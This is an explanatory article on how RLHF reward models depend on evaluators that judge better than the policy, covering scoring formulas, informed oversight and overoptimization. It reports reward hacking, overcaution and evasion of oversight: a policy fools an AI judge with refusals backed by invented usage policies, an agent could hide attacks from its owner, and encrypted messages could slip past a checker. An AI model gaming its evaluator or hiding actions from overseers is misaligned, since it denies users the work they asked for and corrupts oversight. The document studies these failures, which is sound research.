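# Learned reward models and their dependence on evaluators stronger than the policy

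## How a reward model is trained and where the evaluator enters

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an output of an AI system. Developers fit it to an evaluator's judgements about which outputs are better, then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. When the judgements come from people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it in 2022 to turn GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received, into one that follows instructions, and then used it for ChatGPT.

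Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to get a higher reward, so it needs a reward to learn from. An Atari game provides one in its score, but tasks such as answering emails or running a business do not. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning the missing reward from a user's feedback and splitting the work between two parts. The reward model learns what to achieve, and the policy learns how to achieve it. The policy is the AI system being trained, seen as a rule that produces outputs or actions. The evaluator is whoever or whatever supplies the judgements: a person, a person with assistance, or another model.

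The ground truth for an output is the correct judgement of it, whether or not any evaluator can reach that judgement. The reward model learns only from the evaluator's judgements, even where they differ from the ground truth. This matters little while the evaluator is nearly always right, but it becomes a serious problem once the policy is so good at a task that the evaluator can no longer tell the policy's good outputs from its bad ones.

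### From two answers to a trained policy

The standard example of the pipeline is InstructGPT, a family of models built at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors as labelers, who first wrote examples of good answers. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. This produced a passable assistant, which was the starting point for the later stages of training.

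OpenAI then collected comparisons, in which a labeler picks the better of two answers the model gave to the same prompt. To save time, the team showed labelers between four and nine answers at once and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The team gathered rankings on 33,000 prompts. To make the reward model, they took a language model, removed the final layer, which converts the network's internal state into a prediction of the next word, and trained the network to output a single number instead. Training raises that number for the answers labelers preferred and lowers it for the ones they rejected.

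In the last stage, the policy answers some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. No person reads these answers, so the labelers influence this stage only through the reward model. This makes the method practical, because people cannot score every attempt in a long training run. The team could collect comparisons on the improved policy's answers and fit a new reward model, but most of their comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained models. As a result, much of the reward model's scoring was of answers from a policy that the labelers had seen less of.

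### The formulas, with one comparison in numbers

To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired contests. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that the evaluator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

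Only the difference between the scores counts. Adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, so a score on its own is not a grade. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the training loss from this formula by maximum likelihood, that is, by looking for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ the loss is

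$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that the evaluator will pick A with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the evaluator picks A and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the evaluator picks B. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The unexpected label therefore has almost three times as much influence on the scores as the expected one, whether or not it is correct.

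Over many similar comparisons, the gap between the scores of answers A and B settles where the predicted probability of choosing A equals how often evaluators choose it. If A is the better answer and an evaluator picks it 70% of the time because of occasional slips of attention, the gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The slips shrink the gap, but A still scores higher, and more labels make the estimate more precise. If B instead looks better to the evaluator in 70% of cases, perhaps because it contains an error that only a specialist would notice, the gap is −0.85. The reward model then fits its data perfectly but scores the worse answer higher, and more labels from the same evaluator will only reinforce that ranking.

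The policy then trains on the following objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimization, which is training past the point where a higher score still means a better output. In some recent experiments, researchers set $\beta$ to zero because they saw no benefit from the penalty.

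The objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the gap between answers A and B is again 1 in favour of A, and the starting model produces each half the time, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy gives A 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A are $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1. Even if the starting model gave A only once in a hundred tries, a $\beta$ of 0.1 would raise that to 99.6%, while a $\beta$ of 1 would leave it below 3%. Real training stops short of the exact solution but moves in the same direction. With a weak penalty, the policy almost always gives the favoured answer, even though the gap represented only a 73-to-27 preference. The arithmetic is the same when the gap has the wrong sign and favours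 the worse answer.

### What the evaluator, the reward model and the policy each need

The evaluator has to tell better outputs from worse ones among those this particular policy produces. The reward model has to predict the evaluator's choices, including on outputs unlike any in its training data, because training will push the policy toward such outputs if they score well. The policy has to produce outputs that score well, and it is the only one of the three that strictly needs to be able to produce good outputs.

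InstructGPT's reward models predicted a labeler's choices roughly as well as another labeler would have. Labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups and left one out of training, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the held-out group. These figures measure agreement among labelers, or between labelers and a model of them, and not how often the labelers were right.

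The reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network that serve as the usual measure of its size. The largest policy it trained had 175 billion. OpenAI chose the small reward model to save computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. It was good enough: labelers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, at the same size, 85% of the time. So a reward model can be a small fraction of the policy's size and still improve it. (One should remember who gave that 85%. The judges in the final test were labelers much like those behind the training data, so the figure shows that the policy came to please this sort of evaluator, on the everyday requests of 2022.)

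A large evaluator does not guarantee a reliable reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used separate language models as the evaluator, reward model and policy. The evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, was an open model with about 120 billion parameters that scored answers from 0 to 9. The reward models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to reproduce its scores. The policies had between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

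One 8-billion-parameter policy earned very high scores from an evaluator fifteen times its size by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and adding a short assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The evaluator scored these responses highly even though Liu and colleagues had put a rule against score-seeking outputs in its instructions. A person who had asked for a story would have noticed that the response didn't contain one. The same method also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge of a public benchmark called Arena-Hard-V2, where the policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

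A reward model depends on an evaluator that is stronger than the policy in the quality of its judgement. Parameter count is a poor guide to that quality, because an evaluator larger than the policy may judge badly and a smaller one may judge well.

### Four meanings of a "stronger" evaluator

People who call an evaluator stronger than a policy can mean quite different things.

The claim that an evaluator must be stronger than the policy may mean that the evaluator must be able to do the task better, as a grandmaster plays better chess than a novice. Some kinds of training, such as demonstration, do require this. The user must already know how to produce nearly the best behaviour, and Leike and colleagues note that policies trained this way do not typically go far beyond human performance. Much of the appeal of reward modeling is that it does not have this requirement.

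Calling an evaluator "stronger than the policy" may mean that it is good at judging. A reader can tell which of two jokes is funnier without being able to write either. Training with the pairwise loss relies on this ability, and Leike and colleagues base their proposal on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging the work is easier than doing it.

An evaluator can also know more about how an output was produced without necessarily being more skilled. For example, a teacher who sees the working on a mathematics exam can catch two errors that cancel out, which a teacher who sees only the final answer would miss. Lambert makes a similar distinction between outcome reward models, whose labels depend only on whether the final answer is correct, and process reward models, whose labels mark each step of the reasoning.

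Finally, an evaluator can have more time and computation. Liu and colleagues compared reward models that gave a score immediately with reward models that first wrote out their reasoning. After training, the two kinds agreed with the evaluator about equally well on a fixed test set. But when policies were trained against the reward models that scored immediately, their scores from the reward model rose while their scores from the evaluator fell. Policies trained against a 4-billion-parameter reward model that reasoned first scored higher with the evaluator than those trained against a 14-billion-parameter one that did not, and longer reasoning improved the results further. This advantage depended on training the reward models on the evaluator's written reasoning as well as its scores. However, these same runs produced the invented usage policies. Reasoning brought the reward model closer to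 the evaluator but did not help it catch what the evaluator missed.

An evaluator may have an advantage in judging ability, skill at the task, information or time, and often has some of these without the others. An editor with a week and the source documents may judge an article better than a more skilled writer with five minutes. The training uses judging ability directly, and the other advantages help to the extent that they improve the judgement.

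Research on scalable oversight aims to keep evaluation reliable as the policy becomes more capable than an unaided human judge. Most proposals use AI systems to help with the evaluation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses the related term "scaling supervision" for techniques in which AI helps people supervise AI with fewer but better human judgements. It sets two conditions: the supervisor's capability must keep pace with that of the system it supervises, and the supervisor must stay aligned with its developers' intentions. Both are hard to guarantee when the supervisor is an AI system, because someone has to evaluate the supervisor too.

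### Who does the judging in 2025 and 2026

Leading developers use people, automatic checks and AI judges to evaluate model outputs, usually in combination. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the three as a reward model fitted to human preferences, a reward that a program can verify, and a language model that acts as the reward model.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced AI judges with a method called constitutional AI. They wrote about ten principles in plain language. A language model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers in the light of these principles, and the team trained on the rewritten versions. A model then received two answers and one principle, and chose the answer that fitted the principle better. The team fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the policy against it. The general name for this is reinforcement learning from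 AI feedback. It uses the same formulas as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and only the source of the labels changes. In constitutional AI, people still wrote the principles and supplied the labels for helpfulness.

Price explains much of the spread of AI feedback. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. In terms of the worked example, noise shrinks the gap between two answers and bias can reverse it, so AI labels are more prone to the kind of error that extra data will not fix. The rule is only rough, and human evaluators also have consistent blind spots.

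A more recent variant gives the AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt, and scores an answer by adding up the criteria it meets. Automatic checks, such as running a program's tests or comparing a number with the known solution, need no learned judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats such a check as a rubric with a single criterion.

Companies do not publish the full recipes of their leading models, so the proportions of each kind of feedback are uncertain. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its R1 model in 2025 mainly on checkable reasoning problems, then added a final stage that also used reward models for general preferences. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on crowd workers, which suggests that hired people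 still do some of the work. Lambert finds that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data and that companies regard their human data as a major technical advantage over competitors.

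## Why the evaluator was assumed to be stronger or better informed

The idea that the evaluator should be more capable than the policy began as a simplifying assumption. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, described what he called the reward engineering problem, a term he took from Daniel Dewey. An agent A (the policy) acts in an environment and produces a transcript. The designers must turn that transcript into a reward between 0 and 1, so that an agent that learns to earn high rewards also behaves well. To make the problem manageable, Christiano supposed that the designers could consult a second agent H (the evaluator) as often as they liked, and that H was "smarter" than A and made good decisions.

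Christiano considered three ways to use H. In the first, which he called direct supervision, H rates the policy's behaviour, as RLHF does through a reward model. In the second, H does the task and the policy learns to copy H. In the third, the designers watch H, infer what reward H seems to pursue, and train the policy on that reward.

Copying H can fail when the policy lacks H's skill. In Christiano's example, H stacks blocks quickly and the tower falls one time in a hundred. The policy is clumsier, so its quick towers always fall. It should stack slowly, but it can't learn this by copying H, who never does. Inferring the reward from H's behaviour has a similar problem. If H always builds a perfect tower, its behaviour doesn't show whether a tall, shaky tower is better than a short, stable one. An inferred reward function also does the same job as a supervisor who rates the policy directly,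 and it has the same weaknesses.

### Why a smarter evaluator can still be fooled

For direct supervision to work, Christiano argued, H must be better informed than A about what is good. A short piece of probability shows why. Let $U$ be how good an output really is, $I_H$ what the evaluator knows and $I_A$ what the policy knows. Suppose the evaluator gives its best estimate as the rating, $R = \mathbb{E}[U \mid I_H]$. If $I_H$ includes everything in $I_A$, then

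$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid I_A] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid I_A].$$

If the evaluator has all the information the policy has, the output with the highest expected rating is also the output with the highest expected quality, given the policy's information. The evaluator may still make mistakes, but the policy cannot predict them. If the policy has information that the evaluator lacks, the highest-rated output and the best output can differ, even in expectation.

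A smarter evaluator doesn't automatically meet this condition. Christiano's example is a policy that has to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with a few changes. The policy needs to look at only one picture to copy it, but the evaluator would have to consider every existing picture to rule out a copy. Suppose an original is worth 1, a copy is worth 0, and the evaluator thinks that four in five pictures like this one are original. It then rates the picture 0.8 whether or not it is a copy. The computation that produced the picture would show whether it was copied, but the evaluator sees only the picture. If copies also tend to look slightly better, training will favour copying.

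*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) gives an example in which a system plagiarises a novel and rewords it. A text search would miss the plagiarism, but a person comparing the two books would see it at once. The paper also gives a less realistic example, in which one system draws pictures of cats and a second must check that the first is not hiding messages to a third party in the least significant bits of the image, which should be random. If the first system encrypts its messages with the third party's public key, they look like random bits to anyone without the private key. The second system could be far more intelligent than the first and still have no effective way to detect them.

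Christiano called the task of closing this gap "informed oversight". Taylor and colleagues distinguish it from scalable oversight in the older, narrow sense, which means training with little human feedback because feedback is expensive. In informed oversight, the evaluator would not know what feedback to give even if giving it were free.

One way to inform the evaluator is to show it how the policy produced its output. This is easy if the policy consulted a painting while drawing, because a log can record which one. It is much harder if the policy memorised the painting during training, because the copy is somewhere in its weights. Another way is to train the policy to produce a report with each output, such as a list of the books a story borrows from. But an honest report of plagiarism lowers the story's rating, so training for honest reports conflicts with training for high ratings. No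 one knows what a report should contain in general either, since a list of borrowed books would not reveal a message hidden in the story.

William Saunders proposed a third way in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. The evaluator needs only a method with a nonzero chance of catching forbidden actions, and it sets a larger penalty when detection is less likely. If a forbidden action gains the policy $g$ and the evaluator catches it with probability $p$, any penalty above $g/p$ makes the action's expected value negative. For example, if the chance of detection is one in a thousand, a gain of 1 requires a penalty above 1,000.

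The arithmetic is sound, but the detector must produce very few false positives. If it wrongly flags one innocent action in 2,000, a penalty of 1,000 lowers the average reward for honest behaviour by 0.5, half of what cheating would have gained. The policy also has to learn from penalties it rarely encounters in training. And the evaluator needs a method with some chance of catching the offence, which in the encrypted-message case amounts to guessing the key.

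### Whether an evaluator can just reject what it does not understand

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often debated these proposals with Christiano, asked why the evaluator could not just give a low rating to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. This would limit the policy to the evaluator's level, but a stronger evaluator could later raise that limit.

Christiano replied that some actions work well because of regularities that are very hard to discover, and that much intelligent behaviour may depend on such regularities. A developer who forbids these actions will end up with a weaker system than one who allows them. Waiting for a stronger evaluator may not help, because by then the policy will have found more sophisticated actions that the new evaluator can't understand.

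Dai then asked why the evaluator could not reward an action after seeing its good results, without knowing why it works. Christiano answered with the example of an agent that defends a computer system. The system's owner rewards the agent whenever no attack seems to have happened, so the agent can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by keeping the owner from noticing them. The results look the same to the owner, who can tell the two cases apart only by understanding what the agent did.

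Finally, Dai suggested that the evaluator ask how much it would approve of the action if it had come up with the idea itself. Christiano answered that people who work out a sophisticated plan generally understand why it works, whereas the policy's plan comes from a long training process that the evaluator took no part in. Dai replied that people also rely on "this sort of thing worked before", and that someone with a faulty attack detector could drift into measures that only blind the detector. Christiano had already granted that this kind of reasoning is risky, even for an evaluator that judges actions only in advance, and that avoiding it makes the system less capable.

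An evaluator can reject actions it does not understand, but this lowers the policy's performance by an amount that depends on how much of the policy's value lies in those actions. Leike and colleagues mention Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A judge who assessed each move and rejected anything unfamiliar would have rejected Move 37, while a judge who waited to see who won would have rewarded it, because the rules of Go clearly determine the winner.

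### A weaker requirement: evaluating is easier than producing

In 2018 Leike and colleagues replaced the assumption of a smarter evaluator with a weaker one, that for many tasks judging the work is easier than doing it. "Easier" may mean that judging takes less labour, requires fewer insights, or is less difficult in the mathematical sense. Recursive reward modeling, in which trained models help to evaluate later ones, relies on the same assumption.

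Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples: Sudoku and crosswords take a long time to solve but almost none to check, and a website like Instagram took engineers years to build, but it takes very little time to see whether it works.

Leike and colleagues make a more formal case using computational complexity theory, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. One example of such a problem is finding a round trip on a map of towns and roads that visits every town exactly once (a Hamiltonian cycle). With 20 towns, it takes about 20 steps to check that each leg of a proposed route follows a road and that no town comes up twice. Finding a route by brute force might require trying $19!/2$ orders, about $6 \times 10^{16}$. Better methods exist, but all the known ones can take exponentially long in the worst case.

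In the analogy, the policy searches for some $x$ that makes a statement $\varphi(x)$ true, and the evaluator checks whether $\varphi(x)$ holds. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. Leike and colleagues take this as support for their assumption.

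They also make an exception for bare yes-or-no outputs, which can be as hard to evaluate as to produce. An evaluator told only that a map has a round trip has to find one to check the answer. They argue that evaluation becomes easier again once the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to come up with. Here the explanation is the route. But if the answer is that the map has no round trip, asking for an explanation may not help, because nobody knows of a short proof that would work for every such map, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

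Many safety questions turn on the kind of claim that is harder to check. Someone who claims that a program has a security hole can point to the hole, just as someone who claims that a route exists can show the route. To establish that the program has no security hole, they would have to rule out every possible attack.

### What the complexity analogy leaves open

By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that P and NP differ therefore means that some of these problems are hard to solve. It has no bearing on how many of the tasks people want done are easy to check.

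John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made this objection with an example where producing something is easier than evaluating it. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

Christiano thought the example proved little. He compared it with asking for a pile of sand more than six inches high. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, but a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need precise instruments and a careful definition of height. A customer who gets the second pile can ask for a taller one, just as a customer who gets a baffling program can send it back. Wentworth replied that this works less well against an opponent. If something is searching for outputs that fool the customer, the customer will wrongly trust some of them and won't know to send them back.

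Small changes to a task can also remove the evaluator's advantage. A finished Sudoku is trivial to check. In a half-finished one, the digits may break no rule and still make the grid impossible to complete, so the evaluator has to solve the rest to check it. If the policy solved the whole puzzle but submitted only half, the evaluator can ask for the other half, which would prove that the grid can be completed. This works only when the evaluator knows which missing information to ask for.

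Another gap in the analogy is that evaluating work can be easier than producing it and still be hard. A proof that takes a year to find and a month to check fits the assumption of Leike and colleagues, but an evaluator with only an afternoon can't judge it. As policies take on harder tasks, evaluation may move out of a person's reach even if it remains easier than production.

### Refrigerators, contractors and planted bugs

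Wentworth makes a broader case from household objects in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that if he researched his keyboard, water bottle, carpet or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have no reason to remove them. He expects AI systems hired to do alignment research to fail in the same way, because the people hiring them don't know what to look for.

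He also denies that most practical problems fit the complexity analogy. To check whether a refrigerator is the best one for him, he would have to write down a test that the best one passes, but he doesn't know his long-term preferences well enough to do that. Even a mathematical proof would not help, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his preferences were right. When a contractor sends him a large piece of code, formally stating what the code should do is often as much work as writing it. And when a hundred people each build one part of a product and it fails at launch, the person who built the backup connector may never learn whether that part was to blame.

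Several readers objected. One argued that the comparison should hold quality fixed and be about whether checking work of a given quality takes less effort than producing it. He thought a buyer with an hour to spend has done well if the purchase is better than anything they could have made. He also reported that when he looked into popular products, he mostly found clever features he hadn't known about. Another reader thought Wentworth was using "problem" in two senses, one for precise tasks such as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which is probably hard to check, and one for imprecise tasks such as choosing a refrigerator. This reader said the difficulty of choosing a refrigerator shows that people don't know what they want, not that checking is hard.

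The first objection answers the claim that delegation generally fails, since people get enormous benefits from goods they could neither build nor fully inspect. The second seems to me to concede the part that matters for reward models, because an evaluator who can't state what a good output is will still be asked to pick the better of two. If evaluators consistently overlook a defect, more labels will not reveal it, just as more buyers will not reveal a defect that buyers consistently overlook.

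Christiano's main reply was that checking is hard mostly because an attacker can hide a flaw anywhere, so a defender has to look everywhere. Once someone points to the flaw, confirming it is usually easy. Jan Leike makes the same argument about code in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says people are bad at finding bugs in a large codebase, but can tell much more easily whether a possible bug is real if a second model points to it. The proposal therefore needs a good supply of critics, and experiments with assisted judges test how well this works.

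As evidence, Christiano cited a contest in which programmers write innocent-looking code that hides a malicious function. He had looked at some of the entries and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it. He asked for examples of flaws that are hard to confirm even after someone points them out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested unreliable juries as an example of ordinary people failing to recognise a correct objection when a lawyer makes one.

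Christiano responded that software allows a direct test. If Alice says she has found a hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking into the system. This is a good answer for software but a weaker one for a research plan or a policy recommendation, where no quick demonstration is available. Another participant noted that confirming individual bugs never establishes that none are left.

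### Measurements of the gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares how well language models check answers with how well they produce them. The models generated answers, scored their own answers, and discarded those with low scores. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in accuracy, which is positive if the model's checking helps and negative if the model discards too many good answers.

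The table gives relative gaps, in per cent, for the Qwen-1.5 family of open models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In the first kind of check, the model immediately gives a verdict of right or wrong. In the other two, it reasons in writing first, then gives either a verdict or a numerical score.

| Model size (parameters) | Immediate verdict | Reasoning, then verdict | Reasoning, then score | All three combined |
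|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.62 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −1.42 |
| 1.8 billion | 2.36 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 2.14 |
| 4 billion | 4.55 | 2.26 | 2.14 | 4.90 |
| 7 billion | 7.46 | 3.98 | 1.84 | 9.12 |
| 14 billion | −6.09 | 1.79 | 1.69 | −5.60 |
| 32 billion | −2.30 | 3.07 | 1.84 | −2.00 |
| 72 billion | 4.61 | 3.43 | 2.47 | 6.07 |

The smallest model gained nothing from checking its own work. Immediate verdicts helped the 7-billion-parameter model most and hurt the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so a larger model was not always a better judge of itself. Checks that began with written reasoning gave smaller gains but never did harm above the smallest size. Combining the checks helped some models, but it could not make up for the misleading immediate verdicts of two of them. These are older models tested on easy problems, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. The results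 still show that the advantage of checking over producing depends on the model and the method of checking, even on the same task.

Later work sometimes uses the same name for a different quantity. Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues introduced a system called Weaver in 2025 to address the fact that a model given many attempts at a problem often produces a correct answer but fails to pick it out. If a model produces at least one correct answer to 90% of problems but selects a correct one for only 70%, the gap in this sense is 20 points. A large gap here means that checking lags behind generation, whereas in Song and colleagues' sense it means that checking improves the answers. Weaver narrows the gap between producing and selecting correct answers by combining the scores of many imperfect judges.

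*The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the gap for factual knowledge, where there is less reason to expect the judge to have an advantage. A judge can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in. To check a claim about where someone was born without a source, the judge needs much the same knowledge as the model that made the claim.

### How little a weaker judge saves

Experts can mark a few of a new model's answers at high cost, while an AI judge can mark any number for almost nothing. To estimate what share of questions the model answers correctly, developers can take the judge's average mark and correct it for the errors the judge makes on answers that experts have also marked. A theorem that Florian Dorner and colleagues published in 2024 shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no such correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than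 half.

The number of expert labels a judge can save depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its marks and the true ones. With the best correction, the developers need a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the expert labels they would need without a judge. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge marks 90 of the 100 answers correctly. At best, the judge catches all ten wrong answers, and its ten errors are all right answers marked wrong. Then $\rho^2 \approx 0.44$, and the developers need about 560 expert labels instead of 1,000. At worst, the judge passes every answer. It still marks 90 of the 100 correctly, but its marks carry no information and save no expert labels. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in their experiments were smaller than the theoretical limit.

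The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that developers want an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy, and that the judge is no more accurate at marking answers than the model is at producing them. The last assumption excludes the case Leike and colleagues hoped for, in which judging answers is easier than producing them. If the judge in the example made only one error in 100, split evenly between right and wrong answers, the developers could do without almost nine-tenths of their expert labels. The theorem also covers only measuring a model, not training one, although developers need the same expert labels to find out whether their evaluator is biased.

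## What optimization does with an evaluator's mistakes

Training steers the policy towards the kinds of output that the evaluator consistently overrates. A few systematic mistakes can therefore lead to a bad policy, while the policy can still turn out well if the evaluator makes many mistakes at random.

### Random mistakes cost labels

Suppose a careful evaluator would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $q$, and a careless labeler records the opposite choice with probability $e$, whichever answer that choice favours. The recorded votes for A are the votes for A that the labeler got right plus the votes for B that the labeler flipped, so the recorded probability is

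$$(1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q) = e + (1-2e)\,q.$$

With $q = 0.8$ and $e = 0.2$, this comes to 0.68, and A still wins. The order stays the same for any pair of answers as long as the labeler flips fewer than half the choices, because a higher $q$ then always gives a higher recorded probability, and $q = 0.5$ still gives 0.5. At $e = 0.5$ the labels carry no information, and above that they reverse the order.

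Developers need more labels when the labels are noisy. The gap between the two scores shrinks from $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ to $\ln(0.68/0.32) \approx 0.75$, and a 68% majority is harder to tell from a tie than an 80% one. For A's lead to be twice the sampling error, developers need about 7 clean labels or about 27 noisy ones.

Random mistakes also did limited damage in a recent experiment. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the evaluator and added noise that changed 33.6% of its 300,000 labels. Smaller reward models trained on these labels still picked better answers as the number of labels grew, and the improvement followed a curve of the same shape as with clean labels. However, the noise was milder than uniform flipping because it followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so it mostly changed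 the labels of pairs that were close in quality, where a mistake does little harm.

### Systematic mistakes get selected

Suppose that 5% of a policy's outputs contain a flaw that makes the evaluator rate them above every sound output, and that the reward model copies the evaluator perfectly. The flaw might be an invented statistic that makes an answer look well researched. The simplest way to optimize against the reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. It picks a sound answer only if all $n$ are sound, which happens with probability $0.95^n$. For $n = 64$, it therefore picks a flawed answer about 96% of the time.

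For the table, we also assume that the quality of sound answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that the evaluator ranks these answers correctly, and that every flawed answer has a quality of −2.

| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking a flawed one | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −0.10 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.47 |
| 8 | 34% | 0.27 |
| 16 | 56% | −0.34 |
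| 64 | 96% | −1.84 |

A little selection helps, because the evaluator is right about most answers. Average quality peaks with four answers to choose from and falls with more, while the reward model's score keeps rising.

The usual accuracy test would not expose this evaluator. If developers drew two outputs at random, one would be flawed and the other sound only 9.5% of the time. An evaluator who misjudged all of those pairs but was right about every other pair would still be 90.5% accurate. The careless labeler in the earlier example is only 80% accurate, yet with enough labels the resulting reward model ranks the answers correctly.

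Reinforcement learning produces the same rise and fall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives each of two common answers 49% of the time, and their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6. It gives a rare answer, whose acceptability is 0.4, 2% of the time. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature. If that feature is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest reward.

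In the exact solution of the training objective, weakening the penalty $\beta$ first raises the average acceptability of the policy's answers and then lowers it. The starting model averages 0.74. With $\beta = 0.1$ the average rises to 0.82, mainly because the policy replaces the mediocre common answer with the good one. With $\beta = 0.02$ the policy gives the rare answer 86% of the time, and the average drops to 0.47.

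The effect of an evaluator's mistakes also depends on the quality of the outputs it misjudges. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward functions that reverse the order of outputs in different parts of the quality range. When the reversal affects the best outputs, the policy performs acceptably while it stays close to the starting model, but its performance collapses as it moves further away. A reversal among the worst outputs should matter much less, since training moves the policy away from them.

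### Two sources of systematic error

A reward model can score an output wrongly because the evaluator misjudges it or because the reward model predicts the evaluator badly. Write $U$ for the true quality of an output, $H$ for the score that the evaluator's own judgement would give it and $r$ for the reward model's score. The total error is then

$$r - U = (r - H) + (H - U).$$

The term $r - H$ is the reward model's error of fit, and $H - U$ is the evaluator's error. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which looks like an error of fit.

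Developers can tell the reward model's errors from the evaluator's by showing the high-scoring outputs to the evaluator. If the evaluator rejects them, the error is in the reward model, and fresh labels on those outputs can correct it. If the evaluator approves of bad outputs, the error is the evaluator's, and developers need another source of judgement even to notice it.

### How far a policy can train against an imperfect reward model

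Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the error of fit alone. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as a "gold" evaluator and defined its score as the ground truth, so that $H = U$ in the notation above. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

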